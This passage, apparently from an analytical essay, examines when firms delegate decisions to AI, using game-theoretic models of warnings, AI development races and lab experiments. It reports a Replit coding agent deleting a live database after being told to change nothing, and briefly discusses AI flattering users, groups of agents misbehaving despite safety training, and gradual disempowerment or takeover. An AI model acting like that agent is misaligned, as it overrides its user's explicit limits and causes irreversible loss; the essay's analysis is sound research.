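Other tests of professional work also find large gaps. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a deliberately difficult set of tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, the best model scored 12%. Agents often lack the judgement to raise something the client has not known to ask about. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a homeowner asked an agent which of two sale dates was better for tax. The agent correctly answered that both qualified for a large exemption, but did not mention that the exemption would lapse if the sale slipped past August 2027. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that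 such tests meaningfully cover only 208 of 923 American occupations.

Some firms have delegated work to AI and then partly reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and had cut the time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to under two. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant, but he said it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision a month later and admitted that the roles were not redundant. The staff's union said that calls had been increasing.

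Both firms found out quickly that delegation was failing, because dissatisfied callers complain at once, and both could still hire people who knew the work. These cases can't be used to estimate how often delegation fails, because a company whose bot works well has no reversal to announce.

Unsupervised agents have also caused direct losses. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which limits what an agent can do without requiring a person to approve each step. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong advice about fares. That is less than it would cost to employ one person to check the chatbot's answers. The penalties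 may grow. Linford reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents of lost control.

### Advisers and agents

A holdout might hope to get most of the benefit of AI by using it only for advice. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, that this position is unstable. In the essay, a "tool AI" only classifies, predicts or recommends, and people approve and carry out every action, while an "agent AI" acts by itself.

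Branwen gives two reasons why agents should outcompete tools. The first is economic, since an agent does not have to wait for a person and its user can therefore act faster and more often. The second is that agents should be more intelligent. A system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult outside software, and all of this improves its predictions. The user of a tool would then have a slower system that also gives worse advice.

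The economic argument depends on the person's approval adding less than it costs. That was true for the fake-review detector but not for Epoch's research tasks. The argument about intelligence holds only if a system needs freedom to act in order to learn. But a lender could let a system search a database without letting it issue loans. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to a tool's training than an agent's.

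There are many options between advice and full autonomy. Automated trading systems, for example, act without approval but within tight limits. Still, Branwen's forecast about the direction of development has held up well. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to a book on AI risk, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers reported that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

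### Where a holdout loses, breaks even or gains

One comparison covers all four costs. If a mistake costs the firm *L*, review is worth having when *L* × [*eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*] exceeds the combined cost of wages and delay per decision. With the first set of numbers above, review prevents 3.2 mistakes per 100 decisions and costs $8 per decision, so it pays if a mistake costs more than $250. If delay also loses the firm $8 per decision in departing customers, the threshold rises to $500. With the better system, review causes more mistakes than it prevents, so it is not worth having at any *L* unless the mistakes the reviewer catches are much more expensive than the ones the reviewer makes.

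An organisation that keeps humans in the loop while its competitors delegate to AI therefore loses on frequent, low-stakes decisions that AI gets right more often than its staff do, such as spotting fake reviews. It also loses where its staff can check only a small fraction of cases. A hospital that uses no AI at all probably loses on diagnosis too, but one that combines independent judgements from doctors and AI is in a much better position.

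Keeping a human in the loop roughly breaks even where approval adds little to the time or price of the job, as with a five-minute check on a 40-minute task, or where customers will pay for a person. Klarna uses both bots and staff, which suggests that this is partly true of customer service.

Holdouts gain on open-ended work where someone has to notice what nobody asked about, such as designing an experiment, and on actions that are hard to undo, such as changing a live database. This group of tasks may be shrinking, given that Epoch's top score rose from 65% to 82% within about a month.

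Even on such work, a holdout's gain may come too late. A lender wins or loses an applicant on the day of the application, but a loan that a careful officer would have refused can take years to default.

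## What a truthful warning can and cannot change

Suppose the ten lenders in the earlier model all trust an economist, who warns them that automated lending will gradually leave nobody able to understand or reverse their decisions. There is an argument that they will delegate anyway.

1. The parties believe the warning.
2. Most of the harm from each party's delegation falls on others.
3. Whatever the others do, a party gains more by delegating than it loses through its own share of the harm.
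4. No party can bind the rest to hold back.
5. So believing the warning does not change what any party chooses.

If each party chooses once and considers only its own payoff, it follows from premise 3 alone that each will delegate. Premise 2 explains how a choice that is good for each party can be bad for all of them, and premise 4 rules out their deciding jointly instead. Premise 1 rules out the usual explanation, that the parties do not know what they are doing.

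Premise 1 is false if decision-makers doubt the warning. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. If that is why states race, nobody has yet given policymakers a warning they believed, and the claim that such a warning would fail is only a prediction. A survey of managers could test the premise by checking whether those who expect the most harm delegate as much as those who expect none.

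Premise 2 is false if the harm stays with the party that delegates. Klarna's customers, for example, complained to Klarna, not to its competitors, and the company began hiring people again without waiting for anyone else.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of lost consumer demand gives an exact test for premise 3. The threshold is the sales that the sector loses when a firm automates a task, divided by what that firm saves. If the number of firms is no larger than this threshold, none of them automates. Suppose a worker costs 10 and AI costs 8, so automating saves 2, and the sector loses 6 in sales. The threshold is then three firms. With two firms, each would lose 3 in sales to save 2, so both keep the worker. With four, each loses only 1.5, so all four automate. If the cost of AI falls to 2, the saving rises to 8 and the threshold drops below one, so even two firms would automate. Premise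 3 can therefore be false of an industry today and become true as AI gets cheaper.

Premise 4 is false if a court, a regulator or the parties themselves can punish whoever breaks an agreement. Without punishment, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, an agreement is "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost nothing and bind nobody. Firms that compete repeatedly may be able to enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to delegate if a rival does.

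### What the warning is about

An accurate warning may be about the harm to everyone, the harm to the party that delegates, what rivals intend, or how much there is to win. Each row of the table changes one belief and holds the others fixed. As before, *g* is a firm's private gain from delegating and *c* is the harm each delegation does to every firm.

| What the firms learn | Delegating before the news | Delegating after it | Result |
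|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone: *c* is 1, not 0.2 (*g* = 6) | adds 5.8 | adds 5 | All still delegate |
| Harm to the firm itself: its own share is 7, not 1 (*g* = 6) | adds 5 | subtracts 1 | All hold back |
| Rivals' intentions: each has a 20% chance of delegating, not 40% (tipping-point game) | adds 0.66 | subtracts 0.42 | All hold back |
| Size of the prize: *g* is 6, not 0.8 (*c* = 1) | subtracts 0.2 | adds 5 | All delegate |

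Before the news in the first row, the firms believed that *c* was 0.2, expected to finish at 4 each if all of them delegated, and would have opposed a ban on delegation. They now know that they will finish at −4 each, and all of them would support a ban, but without one they act as they did before. Much worse news would not change their actions either. If *c* were 5.9, delegating would still add 0.1 to a firm's own payoff, so all ten would delegate and finish at −53 each.

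A firm that cared about its rivals might respond differently. Delegating costs the nine rivals 9*c* in total, so a firm that counts a rival's loss as a fraction *w* of its own holds back if 9*wc* is larger than *g* − *c*. When *c* is 1, *w* must be above 0.56, which is a lot to ask of a competitor. When *c* is 3, *w* only has to be above 0.11. A grave enough warning could therefore persuade managers with only a little concern for others to hold back, if their shareholders let them.

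In the second row, each firm stops on its own, without needing an agreement or needing to know whether its rivals have heard the news. A harm that falls only on the firm itself can also stop it. Suppose *c* is really 1, but delegating would also ruin a lender's own ability to spot bad loans. The lender will hold back if that damage costs it more than 5. A warning about a firm's own staff, systems or legal exposure may therefore achieve more than an equally accurate warning about society.

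Learning what rivals intend doesn't change a firm's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where delegating is best whatever they do. In the tipping-point game, a firm does best to hold back if it expects fewer than 2.5 of its nine rivals to delegate. If each rival has a 40% chance of delegating, the firm expects 3.6 to do so and delegates too. If the chance falls to 20%, it expects 1.8 and holds back, even though the harm and the prize are the same. Once all ten firms expect restraint, holding back is each firm's best choice, so nobody has to enforce it.

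The news is hard to make credible. Each rival that delegates lowers a firm's payoff by at least 2, so even a firm that plans to delegate wants the others to hold back, and it has reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it. A promise is stronger evidence if the firm expects others to believe it, because keeping it is then also the firm's best choice. Conduct is better evidence than a promise; a lender that hires and trains new loan officers, for example, is spending money it would waste if it planned to automate. The conditional offers of restraint that AI developers made in 2026 raise the same problem of credibility.

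News about intentions can also start the rush. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the American payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In the tipping-point game, a lender that believed this about its own industry would expect at least five of its nine rivals to delegate, and should therefore delegate immediately.

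### When everyone has to know that everyone knows

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the tipping-point game, the outcome can depend on whether a fact is common knowledge or each person only knows it privately.

Suppose the ten lenders in that game at first believe that *c* is 0.2. Even a lender that delegates alone gains 0.5 and loses 0.2, so all of them plan to delegate. The economist writes privately to each lender, explaining that *c* is 2. Each lender would prefer that nobody delegate, and would hold back if it expected the others to. But it doesn't know who else has received a letter, and any rival that hasn't read one will still delegate. If a lender thinks each rival has less than about a 72% chance of having read the letter, it expects more than 2.5 rivals to delegate, so it delegates too.

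A lender that learns all ten received the letter may still suspect that its rivals don't know this and will delegate out of fear of one another. Assuring it that they do know can raise the same doubt one level up, because it may then suspect that its rivals haven't been given that assurance. If the economist reads the letter aloud with all ten lenders in the room, the doubts disappear at every level. Holding back is then a reasonable choice for each lender, although delegating remains an equilibrium if they all expect one another to delegate.

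Announcing the warning publicly makes no such difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because common knowledge matters only when a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A lender with *g* = 6 and *c* = 1 delegates, while one that learns its own share is 7 holds back, and neither choice depends on what rivals know.

Game theorists use the concept of a correlated equilibrium, introduced by the mathematician Robert Aumann, to explain how public information helps in such cases. The players receive signals from a shared source, and none of them can gain by departing from the recommended choice if the rest follow it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that scientific models of risk could serve as such a signal for advanced AI. A published assessment of when lenders should hold back could do this in the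 tipping-point game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where every lender would gain by ignoring it. Hila treats shared standards for disclosing AI use as a coordination problem too. Such standards might be especially useful to lenders, who cannot otherwise see whether a competitor's officers read the files.

### Truthful advisers

Tom Davidson disputes the argument of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful and superhumanly capable assistants where their conduct was leading. These leaders, perhaps dozens of people, would learn that they were about to lose power themselves, which would give them a strong reason to stop. Davidson thinks they could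 coordinate easily because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. He guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The ten-firm model supports the point about the number of firms. Each delegation in the model does 10 units of harm in total. If only two firms shared that harm, each would bear 5, and with *g* = 6 delegating would add only 1 to a firm's payoff. Both would still delegate in a single round and finish at −4. In the quarterly version of the game, however, each would do better to hold back as long as it valued each quarter's payoff at more than one-fifth of the previous quarter's. With ten firms, that threshold is five-ninths.

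David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, has replied to similar objections that even AI representatives fully aligned with each person might not solve important collective action problems, though he is not certain of this. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to commit their own side first. The weaker states might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually disempower them. Duvenaud writes that "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if coordination is too difficult.

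Replies under Davidson's notes raise further obstacles. A commenter from the paper's side concedes that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough, but asks why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones today. Another commenter points out that there is no clearly correct way to split the gains from cooperation, so the parties can agree that a deal is worth making and still fail to make it. The same commenter thinks some people would knowingly let their AI take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, in which case premise 3 holds for them because the loss comes so late.

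Davidson also tries to argue the other side. The elite might number in the hundreds and distrust one another. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. One country's AI might be unable to verify another's promises without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country would refuse for fear of revealing secrets. Davidson found these replies more convincing than expected, but still thinks it unlikely that the market would work so strongly against truth that no warning got through.

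The objection gets its force from the circumstances of Davidson's leaders, not from the truthfulness of their advice. In the ten-firm dilemma, a truthful adviser loyal to a single lender would have to recommend delegating, since the lender gains 5 by doing so whatever the others do. The same adviser would recommend an enforceable agreement if one were available. Davidson's leaders escape the dilemma because they are few, meet repeatedly and stand to lose a great deal personally, so premises 2, 3 and 4 are weaker for them than for ordinary firms. These conditions don't hold for thousands of lenders, hospitals and retailers, each with its own loyal adviser, although governments could impose binding rules on those firms.

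Leaders who keep their own power have no selfish reason to stop a process that takes power from everyone else. Davidson accepts this and regards concentrated power as the more likely danger. Davidson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that everyone, including leaders, will lose control, but a much weaker reason to expect most people to keep it.

Neither side has much evidence on Duvenaud's crux. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews studies in which groups of AI agents behaved badly despite safety training or shared objectives, but notes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Duvenaud's historical example is also ambiguous. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industrialisation happening, yet mostly missed out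 on the new wealth. This shows that people can watch their position decline without preventing it. It would support the argument about competition only if the aristocrats had been trapped by one another's choices, rather than each simply failing to invest in factories.

### Who else hears the warning

A warning to lenders also reaches insurers, customers and courts, who can make delegating less profitable. An insurer that expects more claims from automated lenders can raise their premiums. Customers can pay extra for a human decision, and courts can award damages for harm that a firm knew about in advance. In the ten-firm model, these pressures have to cost a delegating firm more than 5 in total to deter it. If premiums rise by 2, the firm forgoes 1.5 that customers would have paid for human decisions, and expected damages are 2, then delegating leaves it 0.5 worse off, and lenders hold back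 out of self-interest.

Insurers and courts mainly respond to harm that someone can claim compensation for. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may be able to sue, but it is hard to see who would sue over lenders gradually losing the ability to judge loans. Voters can deal with that kind of harm better because they can elect a government that sets rules for every lender at once.

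Companies may spend heavily to prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. Competition between countries is another obstacle. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that states should minimise rules on AI because outrunning their adversaries matters more. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop and then find that they cannot keep that promise, so voters will be disappointed however they vote.

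That forecast is more plausible for weapons or frontier AI than for lending. If a country's lenders mostly served customers at home, requiring a loan officer's approval would put them at little disadvantage abroad. The government could change the payoffs for every lender in the market without first persuading other governments to do the same.

### When a warning advertises the prize

A system powerful enough to be very dangerous is often powerful enough to be very useful, so people who hear an accurate warning about the danger may also learn that they have more to gain. Suppose the ten firms hold back because they believe that *g* is 1.5 and *c* is 2. A truthful expert then tells them that the technology is much more powerful than they thought, with *g* at 6 and *c* at 4. The harm is twice what they believed, but the gain is four times as large, so delegating now adds 2 to a firm's own payoff.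 All ten firms delegate and each finishes at −34, which is worse than if they had not heard the warning.

Critics of warnings about AI have made this complaint for years. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a republished *Nature* editorial from 2023, argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links talk of AGI as a tool for global dominance to projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion American initiative to build AI infrastructure. It is hard to tell how much of that money the warnings attracted, because investors also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest.

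The danger can itself become an argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make AI safe. They reply that the plan works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Katja Grace described a related worry in TIME in 2023, that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one may decide the future. For someone who thinks this way, a graver warning makes losing the race look worse and so strengthens the case for continuing.

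Warnings about the technology should also be kept separate from claims that a race is under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The distinction is useful because the narrative can be false. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted in the West by people who often stand to benefit from it.

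A correction might have to come early. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the arms-race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection likewise think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. In the tipping-point game, for example, a false rumour that four rivals were about to delegate would lead all ten lenders to delegate. Someone could truthfully expose the rumour afterwards, but a lender that then went back to human judgement alone would lose 3.9.

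## Formal race models and an experiment

Rivals may receive accurate information about each other's progress as well as about the danger they face. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that information about progress can make a race more dangerous even when everyone in it already knows the odds of disaster. Their model and its successors describe teams building powerful AI, who save time by skimping on safety. A lender that removes its loan officers similarly gives up a safeguard to gain speed.

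### Knowing how close a rival is

Each team in the model has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster for everyone. If the winning team's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

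A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and capabilities range up to 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.5, but each knows only its own. In equilibrium, each sets its safety at half its capability, so A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.75. A wins with a performance of 0.8 to B's 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

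Now suppose both teams learn both capabilities. If B cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it will finish ahead and get almost 0.7 instead of the 0 it gets when A wins. A then has to cut its own safety to stay in front, B can undercut it again, and so on. The cutting stops only when A's safety is down to 0.1, because B then cannot overtake A even with no safety. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 90%.

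News that a rival is far behind has the opposite effect. If B's capability were 0.4, A could take every precaution and still win, since A would perform at 0.6 and B could reach only 0.4. The chance of disaster would fall from 20% to zero.

A can choose more safety when enmity is lower. Let *s* be A's safety, *d* its lead in capability and *e* the level of enmity. B can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − *d*, so its payoff from overtaking is roughly *s* − *d*. If B lets A win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better for B whenever *s* is above *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the most safety A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.1, that maximum is 0.1 when enmity is 1 and 0.2 when enmity is 0.5.

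With enmity set to 1 and maximum capability set to 2, the chance of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities, is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster is zero and each team has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

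Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. In their model, it arises only under some conditions. With enmity and the maximum capability both at 0.5, their formulas give a 78% chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when capabilities vary widely. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, whereas when capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close.

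Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When enmity and maximum capability are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, even its own, going from two teams to five raises that chance from 50% to 80%. The exception is when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, because extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

Each team in this model cuts safety even though it knows exactly how much risk this adds, so the teams would learn nothing new from a truthful warning.

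### How surely a small lead wins

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the slightest lead in performance is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article, relaxed this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If a state leads by *d* in performance, its chance of winning is

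1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Decisiveness matters most to states that know they are evenly matched. Suppose one of two equally capable states cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *x*. Its chance of winning rises by *mx*/4, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by *x*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 2/(*me*). The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so with enmity *e* at 0.9, it is 26% when decisiveness *m* is 3, 63% when *m* is 6 and 89% when *m* is 20.

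Public information about capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance of catching up and the leader has little to fear. States that discover they are close cut safety measures to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the harm from close matches outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, as Armstrong and colleagues found when enmity is strong. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states quickly become more careful because cutting corners no longer helps them much. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, so public information eventually becomes safer.

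In one simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. At that level, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. They acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so the model does not show which side of this threshold the AI race is on. But they think decisiveness rises as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly well. The same disclosure might therefore calm a race early on but intensify it near the end.

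They illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without offering proof. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, clearly showed the Americans that a close rival had got ahead, and they sped up their own satellite programme.

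These cases fit the model only loosely. States in the model may lack information about a rival, but nobody deceives them, whereas the American missile estimate was wrong. The missile case is better evidence for the value of correcting a false belief than for the effect of publishing capabilities in general.

In an extension of the model that more closely resembles delegation, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each state's caution slows only itself but makes both safer. Lenders are similarly placed, since those that lose customers stay in business and keep adding to the general loss of control.

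### Racing towards an expected loss

A competitor may race even for something it expects to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size and to lose if it is above that size, but they race in both cases.

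A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose every firm in the race is equally likely to reach AGI first, success is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm loses 20 in a disaster, whether or not it raced. Each firm that races adds four percentage points to the chance of disaster.

| Firms racing | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out alone |
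|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 16% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 20% | −2.4 | −3.2 |

The critical size here lies between three firms and four. With four or five firms, all would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would give each a payoff of 0. But a firm that drops out alone still faces the disaster the others may cause, and it gives up its chance of the prize. Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

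This could explain why heads of AI companies warn about AGI while spending billions to build it. A firm above the critical size can believe its own warning and still do best by racing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind everyone relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago News, when there are only a few firms, more resources may make the outcome safer because developers have more to spend on safety.

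Accurate information is also useful in the model. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its rivals' best reply is to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the ten-firm model of delegation, a rival's restraint has no such effect, because delegating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even a warning of extreme harm would not change a player's choice between leading and following. Investors who face a large and uncertain loss normally do well to wait, but the prospect of coming second removes much of the value of waiting. In this model, a catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower alike, so a player subtracts the same expected harm from both options. The difference between them is therefore the same whether the expected harm is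 2 or 2,000.

But the harm cancels out only if a player's own choice leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. In the table, a firm that drops out lowers that chance by four points. If a disaster cost each firm 50 instead of 20, a firm in a five-firm race would expect −8.4 from racing and −8.0 from dropping out. Dropping out becomes the better choice once a disaster costs more than 40. A warning about severity can therefore deter a selfish competitor if the harm is large enough for the competitor's own small contribution to the risk to matter.

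### When rivals can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk disaster only while the leader is beyond it. The firms can keep pace with the threshold without crossing it if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach.

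Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that speeds up gets a head start. Suppose the threshold advances at half of full development speed and systems stay hidden for a year. A firm that secretly develops at full speed will gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and the rival may never catch up.

Transparency makes a difference only at intermediate levels of risk. Even at those levels, racing together remains an equilibrium for any length of delay, so transparency can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

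The two models therefore disagree about the effect of knowing a rival's position. In a race with a single choice, learning that a rival is close makes a team cut safety. When firms can keep responding to each other, knowing a rival's position lets them punish a breach, so they may not need to race to protect themselves. The single-choice model is more relevant near the end of a highly decisive race, when a team may have no time to respond.

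### People in a simulated race

People do not always choose as game theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as heads of rival technology companies. In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 versus 1 against a safe rival and 2 versus 0.6 against an unsafe one.

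The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but participants could not know which round would be the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, or half that in a tie. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a company that chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Participants could see both companies' last moves, progress and earnings, and the risk that had built up.

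Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that participants would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%. They found no significant difference in the frequency of unsafe choices. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. They later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%.

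Theory gives a reason to expect a difference between risks of 60% and 90%. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar race for a very large prize. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, everyone in their model does better with unsafe development if the risk is below 33%. Above 78%, safe development is better for everyone and also prevails. Developers face a dilemma between these two levels, because safe development would be better for everyone but unsafe development spreads. The experiment had a smaller prize and different timing, so these boundaries are only a guide. However, Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis of their own game also points to a difference. At 90%, the game has a single equilibrium, in which players start safely and then copy their rival, while at 60% unsafe strategies are in equilibrium.

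This result fits poorly with the idea that accurate information about harm to oneself is enough to change behaviour. Participants in the 90% group risked their own earnings and could see the risk grow, yet they still often chose Unsafe. The risk may still have had an effect. Although the average levels of unsafe play did not differ significantly, the most common level was lower in the 90% group.

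After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han explored what did predict unsafe choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest predictor was the rival's previous move. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of that participant choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

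The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. This estimate was barely significant with first-round choices included (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without them (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore states the finding more strongly than the regressions support.

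These associations also do not establish causation, because each player's moves depend on both players' earlier moves. An aggressive participant might provoke a rival's unsafe move and then keep playing unsafely for the same reasons as before. If participants were copying each other, though, restraint could have spread the same way as recklessness, provided rivals could see it.

In the experiment, a setback hit only the company that had taken the risk. When a firm delegates to AI, some of the harm can fall on others, so the firm has less reason to be careful than these participants had. Fernández Domingos and Han also gave every participant a rival and full information about the risk, so their results cannot show how people would have played without competition or whether uninformed players would have taken more risks.

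### Knowing where the danger begins

Economists have tested shared harm more directly in experiments designed around climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to the group, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a catastrophe cost every member about €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of which were binding.

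When the students knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. The 20 groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips contributed about half as much on average. Sixteen of them made the catastrophe certain, the other four left its probability at 80% or more, and all 20 suffered it.

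The reason is how much a single chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the other nine students have given 135 chips, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and save €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that reduction, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

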